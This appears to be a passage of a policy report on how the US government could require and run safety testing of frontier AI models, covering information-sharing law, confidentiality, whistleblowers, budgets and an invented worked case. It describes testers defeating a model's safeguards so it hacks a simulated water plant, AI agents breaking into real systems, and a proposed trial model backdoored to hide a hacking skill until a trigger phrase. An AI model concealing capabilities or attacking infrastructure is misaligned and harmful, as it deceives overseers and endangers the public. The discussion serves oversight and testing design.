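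*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch. That help would still be worthwhile. Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, called in August for "ruthless prioritization" because models now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

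Gold Eagle handles software flaws, so it would not carry most of the information in a testing programme. It is also not a channel for reporting incidents. If an agent broke into an American version of the Medicare portal, the developer could send the flaw to Gold Eagle but would have to report the break-in elsewhere. Gold Eagle has no obvious place for a finding that a new model is unusually good at attacking power stations, though the grid's operators would want to know about it.

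### A 2015 law with six days left

Companies hesitate to give Gold Eagle their findings partly because they can't tell what will happen to the information. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said there was little detail about the protections offered. The best protections come from an older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

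The 2015 law covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", which are roughly signs of an attack or weakness and ways to counter it. Lawyer Brad Karp explains that a company that shares them properly is protected from liability and from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, and keeps its legal privilege. Wiley's alert also lists antitrust protection and protection from regulatory enforcement.

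As of 5 December 2026, the cyber information-sharing law is in force, but it expires on 11 December, the same day as most of the Defense Production Act. The September funding bill set that date (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the law to 2035 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). He will lose the chair when Democrats take over in January, which may make a long renewal easier.

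A lapse would not make sharing illegal, and the law would still protect what companies had already shared. But a cautious lawyer might tell a client to hold back new findings until Congress acted.

Even a permanent renewal of the 2015 law would leave a large gap. A software flaw that a model discovers fits the law's definitions well, but a test result showing that the model helps novices grow a virus almost certainly doesn't, because it doesn't involve an attack on a computer. A testing statute therefore needs its own protections for biological and loss-of-control findings.

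### Public records, regulators and California's suit

California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and New York's exemption continues to apply when its regulator sends a report to another government body. But a state can't control federal records law. If New York forwarded a report to CISA, a journalist could request CISA's copy, and CISA would need a federal exemption to withhold it. The exemption for confidential business information would often apply, but Congress could remove the doubt with a one-sentence exemption for these reports.

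That exemption should cover only weights, code, working exploits and the details of dangerous biology, and the findings should be public. From January 2028, New York's regulator will publish yearly figures on incidents without naming companies. These figures will help people spot trends, but a hospital choosing between two models would learn nothing about either from them.

Developers worry at least as much about lawsuits. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, calling it a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The suit did not depend on a confidential report, because the attack was already public. But California also collects incident reports, and New York's law requires its regulator to consider sending reports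 to the attorney general. Company lawyers will therefore want reports to be as short as the law allows.

CIRCIA bars the use of an incident report as evidence but lets officials and victims prove the same facts from other records. A developer can therefore report candidly without weakening its position in court, and can still be sued over the incident. This is better than immunity, which would stop the state from suing over a reported incident and so give the most careless developers the strongest reason to report.

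Test results need a slightly different limit, because under a release condition officials have to use them to decide about the release. The statute should allow officials to use the results for that decision and for any emergency order over the same danger, and should bar other agencies from using them in unrelated disputes. CAISI could then tell the export bureau about a model that helps foreign hackers, but the bureau would need its own evidence before restricting the model.

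### Warnings between rivals

In 2026 an outside partner accidentally connected tests of Anthropic's models to the internet when they were supposed to be sealed off from it. Any other developer using that partner needed to know at once, but no American law required a warning, and a company gains little from helping a competitor avoid embarrassment.

Because of the June export controls, a company that finds a way around a rival's safeguards now knows that telling officials could take the rival's model off the market. It might sensibly report the weakness to the government, but it has less reason to tell the rival first and allow time for a fix.

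Antitrust law is another obstacle to sharing information, though probably a smaller one. Competitors may usually exchange technical facts about a hazard, but they may not agree on prices or on how much to sell. An agreement that nobody will release a model before December looks a lot like an agreement to limit sales. Lawyers who can't predict whether a discussion of hazards will lead to such an agreement tend to advise against having it.

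A statute could protect exchanges about incidents, failed safeguards and testing methods, but not about prices, customers or release dates. It should not protect joint pauses, though some people worried about advanced AI would like it to. Protecting them would let a few rich companies decide together when the public gets a product, with no official answerable for the choice. If a pause is needed, the government should order it under a law that sets its limits.

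### Secrets the government holds

Classification mostly limits what the government can tell developers. The NSA might learn that a model can exploit a controller in a foreign weapons system but be unable to tell the developer which controller. Khan argues that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use classified knowledge in model testing don't exist in usable form, and that building them may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

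Two ordinary practices would help. The government could clear a few engineers and one senior manager at each developer before the first test, since a clearance can take months and a testing window lasts weeks. Many AI researchers are foreign nationals who can't normally get a clearance, so the developer may have to choose from a small group. Testers could also write an unclassified version of every classified finding, stating what the developer should block but not why. That version will sometimes be too vague to act on, in which case the cleared engineers will have to work from the classified one.

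Agencies need a deadline for sharing information with each other more than they need new clearances. Once the rule under CIRCIA is in effect, a federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident must pass it to CISA within 24 hours. A testing law could set the same limit for CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department, requiring whichever of them finds a severe danger in another's area to tell that agency within 24 hours.

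### Who tests first, Washington or London

In September 2026 the National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Politico and Bloomberg, to which a British official confirmed the request. An American official told Politico the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. "Because they're American companies," the official added, "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

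Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, and announced that only a set of US organisations had access while it worked with the government to widen the group. It is unclear how much the request influenced this decision, since Anthropic's pause on some outside cyber tests after the July incident would also explain it.

The White House's argument about timing has merit, because a model that finds flaws in American power stations is a risk in anyone's hands until the operators patch them, and each extra tester is another place from which the model could leak. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If UK AISI has to wait and the release date doesn't move, the model gets less testing before release. Some of the added risk would fall on American users, since developers have credited the British testers in their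 safety reports with finding weaknesses in models that Americans use.

A better arrangement would give the US government a head start of perhaps ten days, then let both institutes test at once and exchange results. It would need a written agreement on who may see the findings, and should also cover incidents. Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, met Sam Altman in September and said Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to Bot Mutiny. If a federal agency receives a report that an American model has broken into an ally's system, the agency should call the ally that day.

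### Protecting the people inside

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

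The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers sent. A company may legitimately fire someone for mishandling secrets, even secrets about safety, but it could also use a confidentiality policy as a pretext. Existing law would make it hard for a court to protect the researchers in either case. SB 53 protects people who disclose dangers from catastrophic risk to regulators or their employer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).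 METR is a private nonprofit, not a regulator or the researchers' employer.

Whistleblower protection matters for any design that relies on private auditors. Auditors learn a great deal from engineers who volunteer that a test was easier than it looked, and engineers will stop doing so if they can be fired for it. The FRONTIER Act would create licensed verifiers but has no whistleblower clause, so Congress would need to add one that protects good-faith disclosures to the testing agency, a licensed verifier and the relevant committees of Congress. The clause should override confidentiality agreements only for disclosures to those recipients. An employee who posted a working exploit online would get no protection, and an employee whose concern involved classified results would take it to an inspector general with the right clearance.

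## A plan written out: tasks, deadlines, money and a worked case

If the President decided to require tests, his staff would have to turn the decision into an order, agency rules, a budget request and probably a bill before developers had to do anything. OMB reviews all four. It has cleared draft bills and orders since the 1930s and significant rules since the early 1980s, according to Rudalevige (2020), and its role in the budget gives it leverage over departments. The illustrative dates below assume that the President asks for options in January 2027 and signs an order on 1 March.

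### From a decision to an order

One White House office would write an options paper, and the agencies would comment on it. For each of three options (voluntary agreements, required evaluation and a release condition), the paper should give the legal authority, the cost and any agency's objection in that agency's own words. A sensible due date is 12 February, when the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days probably end, so that the President gets all the advice together. The White House would have to borrow staff. The House Science Committee (2026) puts OSTP's whole budget at $8.0 million a year, less than CAISI's.

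The order would then follow the route President Kennedy set out in *Preparation, presentation, filing, and publication of Executive orders and proclamations* (Office of the Federal Register, 1962). The agency that drafts an order sends it to OMB's director with a letter explaining its purpose and effect. If the director approves, the Attorney General checks the draft's form and legality. The Office of the Federal Register then checks for typing errors and passes the draft to the President. In an urgent case, the Attorney General can send it straight to the President. If OMB's director or the Attorney General disapproves, the draft can go to the President only with a statement of the reasons, though he can still sign it.

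The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel does the legal check, and for a testing order it would need to ask who makes each decision. Before President Reagan's 1981 order on regulation, the office advised that a President may generally oversee how agencies write rules, and that the order did not displace functions Congress had given to particular agencies (the Office of Legal Counsel's *Proposed Executive Order Entitled “Federal Regulation”*). By that reasoning, Trump could tell the Commerce Secretary to consult the National Cyber Director before demanding a developer's records, but the Secretary should make the demand. If the new order makes anything binding, it should also expressly amend Order 14409's disclaimer of licensing, because companies would otherwise quote the old text in court.

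### Rules and the ten-respondent threshold

A binding rule takes much longer than an order. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, reviews significant rules before an agency proposes them and again before the agency makes them final. OIRA has up to 90 days for each review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025). A testing rule would count as significant because it raises novel legal and policy issues, even if it cost companies little.

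If Commerce takes 60 days to draft the rule, 60 to collect comments and 60 to revise it, then waits 30 days before it takes effect, the process would take 210 days. Two full OIRA reviews would add 180 days, so the rule would start in late March 2028. OIRA can work faster when the President cares about a rule, but Biden's Commerce Department took more than ten months just to propose its reporting rule. The two reviews alone could also use up the full 180 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for its regulations. Commerce would also need to deal with Trump's "one in, 10 out" policy on regulations, probably by seeking a national security exemption.

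The Paperwork Reduction Act is a less obvious obstacle. It requires an agency to get OMB's approval before putting identical questions or reporting duties to ten or more people or companies within 12 months. The Act probably applies here, even though Khan counted only about five frontier developers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), a reporting duty in a rule of general applicability counts as reaching ten, however few companies it covers. OMB presumes the same of a request to most of an industry. Separately incorporated affiliates also count individually, so if five developers each passed a questionnaire to one subsidiary, it would reach ten.

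Approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act takes about four months. The public gets 60 days to comment, and OIRA then has 60 days to decide, including a second comment period of 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024) explains that an agency that skips approval can't penalise anyone for failing to answer. The Act also covers voluntary requests, but losing the power to penalise would matter far more for a required evaluation. OMB can give emergency approval for up to 90 days, for instance if delay is reasonably likely to harm the public.

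The Act mostly concerns questions. The regulation generally excludes facts that an agency's employees or agents learn by direct observation, and requests to a single company. CAISI could therefore run its own tests on a model while its standard questionnaire was still waiting for approval. It should keep the tests and the questionnaire separate from the start, so that a fault in the paperwork doesn't delay the testing.

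### The bill and the money

Commerce would send its draft bill to OMB, which would circulate it to every affected agency. According to *Legislative Coordination and Clearance* (Vought, 2025), an agency may accept the draft, propose amendments or offer a complete substitute, and OMB's staff help the agencies settle their differences. If the bill conflicts with the administration's objectives, Commerce may not send it to Congress. Testimony on pending bills also needs clearance, so if a committee considering a testing bill asked CAISI's director whether the office could do the work, OMB would read the answer first.

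Congress doesn't have to wait for any of this, since a member can introduce a bill without the administration's help. An administration draft would still be useful because it would show Congress which duties the agencies think they can carry out.

Funding follows a separate calendar. A budget request goes from NIST to Commerce, then to OMB, and then to the House and Senate (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%. CAISI has not yet received the increase, because the stopgap law holds agencies at the previous year's levels.

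New money for a plan signed in March would normally arrive in October 2027 at the earliest. By law, the President's budget request for the fiscal year starting then is due in early February, but the last budget came out in April, so there might still be time to add the plan. OMB would also have to review the whole programme together, because its budget examiners work in separate offices that each cover a cluster of related agencies (Riccard, Brass and Schwemle 2023, *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)*). Otherwise, examiners for Commerce, Energy and the Pentagon could each cut a small testing item without noticing that the other two agencies depended on it.

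Until October, Commerce would have to use money it already has. IFP, a think tank that has estimated the cost of CAISI's work, suggests moving NIST funds, using a Commerce fund for one-time expenses, selling evaluations to other agencies and borrowing their staff. The extra $17 million in the budget request would be about 2% of what NIST's laboratories received in 2026. Taking it only from NIST's other AI work would cut that work's funding by about 38%, since it had $45 million after CAISI received its $10 million, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP also notes that Congress gave CAISI "up to" $10 million, so lawyers would need to check whether Commerce may add to it.

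Order 14409 shows why a plan should include funding for each task. The order required the Treasury to build a vulnerability clearinghouse, but the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it.

### What every design needs

All three designs need a list of covered developers, secure places to test, staff, a channel for reports and terms of confidentiality.

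In a May letter to Trump, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed a spending or revenue test for the list. It would cover developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. Companies would have to include their affiliates in these totals. Accountants can apply this test without running a model, so it suits a yearly list. It would miss a small developer that found a much cheaper method, so Commerce should also be able to add a developer by name, with written reasons.

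The government could use the Energy Department's laboratories and the research centres that Liu recommended in the Federation of American Scientists paper as test sites, so it doesn't have to build them all. Computing space may be scarcer than test sites, and the America First Policy Institute wants a rapid expansion of secure AI computing for sensitive work.

Staff need a rule on conflicts of interest. ARI suggests that reviewers step aside while their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. The aim is sound, but the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so its testers might have to stop testing Anthropic's models while the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court. It would be better to apply the rule only to officials who make decisions and let the testers continue.

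The confidentiality terms can start from those in Order 14409, which already mention insider risk, but they should also specify when testers must delete a model.

This table is an illustration of how an order could assign the common tasks. All the dates are in 2027.

| Task | Lead agency | Authority | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the list of covered developers and a way to contest it | Commerce | The order; a statute before the list can bind anyone | 31 March |
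| Find interim money and borrow staff | Commerce, with OMB | Existing appropriations | 31 March |
| Open one channel for incident reports, staffed day and night | CISA | Existing cyber defence duties | 31 March |
| Publish the standard questionnaire for comment | CAISI | Paperwork Reduction Act | 31 March, for approval around the end of July |
| Publish standard confidentiality terms | Commerce, with Justice | The order and developers' agreement | 15 April |
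| Check that test sites can contain an agent | Energy and the NSA, each for its own sites | Existing contracts | 30 April |
| Publish criteria for trusted partners | NIST, with the NSA and CISA | The order | 30 April |
| Send a draft bill to Congress | Commerce, after OMB clearance | The President's power to recommend laws | 28 May |
| Complete a trial on a model already on sale | CAISI | The developer's consent | 30 June |

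One named White House official should keep the timetable and report missed dates to the President. The remaining tasks depend on which design the President chooses. This second table, like the first, is an illustration.

| Design | Further task | Lead agency | Authority | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements | Offer every listed developer the same published terms, including a maximum review period | CAISI | Developers' consent | 30 April 2027 |
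| Required evaluation | Demand existing test results | Commerce | Section 705, if Congress keeps it in force | 30 April 2027, with emergency paperwork approval |
| Required evaluation | Begin the duty to submit models | Commerce | New statute | 180 days after enactment |
| Release condition | Publish the standard that a model must meet | Commerce, using CAISI's methods | New statute | Nine months after enactment |
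| Release condition | Rehearse a block, an appeal and a release | Commerce and Justice | New statute | 11 months after enactment |
| Release condition | Begin the condition | Commerce Secretary | New statute | One year after enactment |

### How many testers

A simple formula gives the average number of people needed to run the tests:

testers needed = releases a year × testers per evaluation × weeks per evaluation ÷ working weeks a year

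If five developers each release four models or major updates a year, there will be 20 evaluations a year. If each evaluation occupies eight people full time for 30 days, or about 4.3 weeks, and people work 46 weeks a year, the work requires 20 × 8 × 4.3 ÷ 46, or about 15 testers. The figure of eight people is a guess, and doubling it would double the number of testers.

The length of an evaluation matters just as much. The table applies IFP's figure of about $350,000 a year per technical employee, including overheads, to the three periods that BGR reported from the negotiations over Order 14409.

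| Length of each evaluation | Testers needed on average | Yearly staff cost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 | $2.5 million |
| 30 days | 15 | $5.3 million |
| 90 days | 45 | $15.8 million |

These averages are too low for planning because developers' submissions can overlap. If four developers submitted models in the same week, CAISI would need 32 testers at once, at a cost of $11.2 million a year. IFP's allowances for further overheads, contractors and computing would bring the total to about $14.5 million. That is more than CAISI's current appropriation but well within the $28.0 million request.

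The request would still leave only $13.5 million for everything else. IFP estimates that a fully equipped CAISI would need $84 million a year, including $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards. Hacking tests go out of date within months. Testers could write new tests in quiet weeks, but a CAISI with $28 million would probably run its existing tests on time and fall behind in making new ones. FedScoop (2026) reported that Kratsios has said CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", so the request may have support in the White House.

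### One model, from notice to release

Alder and its model Heron are invented. Alder wants to offer Heron to the public as a hosted service on day 141, and CAISI has enough staff to start at once.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Alder tells CAISI that it has begun to train Heron. |
| 70 | An early version does well on a short hacking test. CAISI books eight testers and asks the NSA and Energy for help. |
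| 100 | Training ends. Testers watch Heron do long jobs in a sealed network before Alder lets it work unattended on its own systems. |
| 110 | Alder submits Heron in two versions, with and without safeguards. The 30 days begin. |
| 123 | Testers get past the safeguards, and Heron breaks into a simulated water plant. |
| 124 | The testers repeat the attack. |
| 125 | CAISI shows Alder how they did it and warns CISA. The company that makes the plant's control software gets supervised access to Heron. |
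| 140 | CAISI reports that the safeguards failed. The 30 days end. |
| 147 | Alder submits stronger safeguards for a two-week retest. |
| 161 | CAISI reports that the attack no longer gets through, along with the number of attempts its testers made. |

Until day 123 the designs differ mainly in what Alder could refuse to do. Under voluntary agreements it could have given no notice on day 1, or withdrawn Heron on day 124 when the results looked bad. A duty to be tested would make either choice an offence, provided that the statute also required notice of training. After the failed test, the designs lead to different results:

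| Design | Earliest lawful release | What happens to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements | Day 141, with the old safeguards | Alder decides whether to act on it |
| Required evaluation | Day 141, with the old safeguards | CAISI publishes it without the method, and Alder may reply |
| Release after a test | Day 141, with the old safeguards | The result doesn't affect the release |
| Release after a test, with a halt power | Day 141, unless the Secretary orders a halt | The Secretary decides whether it justifies a halt |
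| Release after a pass | Day 162, with the new safeguards | It blocks the release until the retest |

A careful company would wait until day 162 under any of these rules. The law matters most if a rival releases a similar model on day 135 and Alder's managers feel they can't wait three more weeks. Publishing the report might stop them, because few water companies would buy the product after reading it. But the attacker needs only a subscription, and Alder may earn most of its money from customers who have never heard of CAISI.

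The extra three weeks provide some protection, but somebody may still get past the new safeguards on day 163. By then the maker of the control software will have had 37 days instead of 16, and this added time may be the more valuable result if the maker uses it to issue a patch.

The case changes if Alder wants to publish Heron's weights. Users could remove the safeguards, so the improvement on day 147 would make no difference. Under every design except a required pass or a halt power, Alder could publish on day 141 and nobody could undo it. Under a required pass, Heron would fail again on day 161, and the Secretary would have to let Alder publish or ask a court for more time. Alder could offer the hosted version while water plants installed the patch.

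If CAISI had missed its deadline, the single extension suggested earlier would have run to day 170. Alder could then have released the hosted version without a finished test.

### Trying the plan out and ending it

The June trial should check whether laboratories can find a deliberately hidden capability. A developer could train a model to hide a hacking skill until it received a particular phrase, then send it to CAISI with several ordinary models. Two laboratories would test all the models independently. If neither found the hidden skill, officials would know the tests had missed it before a law depended on them. Commerce should also rehearse routine procedures, such as making sure a report sent on a Saturday night reaches someone who can read it.

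Once the programme was running, officials should publish four measures every year:

- the share of evaluations that testers finished on time
- the number of serious problems they found that the developer had missed
- how closely two laboratories agreed about the same model
- the number of later incidents that a test should have predicted

The total number of evaluations is easier to count but is a poor measure of whether they did any good. A fall in the number of missed problems could be a good sign, because a developer that expects government testers may test more thoroughly itself. ARI recommends audits by the Government Accountability Office, whose staff could compare developers' testing before and after the programme began. The expense would be hard to justify if, after two years, government testers had found almost nothing new and developers' own testing had not improved.

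The order could expire on 1 September 2028, 18 months after signing, unless the President renewed it with the first year's results attached. OMB's approval of the questionnaire would lapse within three years anyway. A statute could run for five years, and the Government Accountability Office could report in the fourth so that Congress had time to read its findings before voting.

Expiry dates can also end a law that nobody meant to end, which could happen on 11 December to the Defense Production Act and the 2015 law on sharing cyber information. A testing statute could reduce that risk by extending the duty to submit models for one year if Congress had not voted by the expiry date. Any power to block a release should still end on the original date, since it is the easiest power to abuse. Testers would have 30 days to delete the developers' weights but would still know how to attack the water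 plant afterwards, so the confidentiality rules should never expire.
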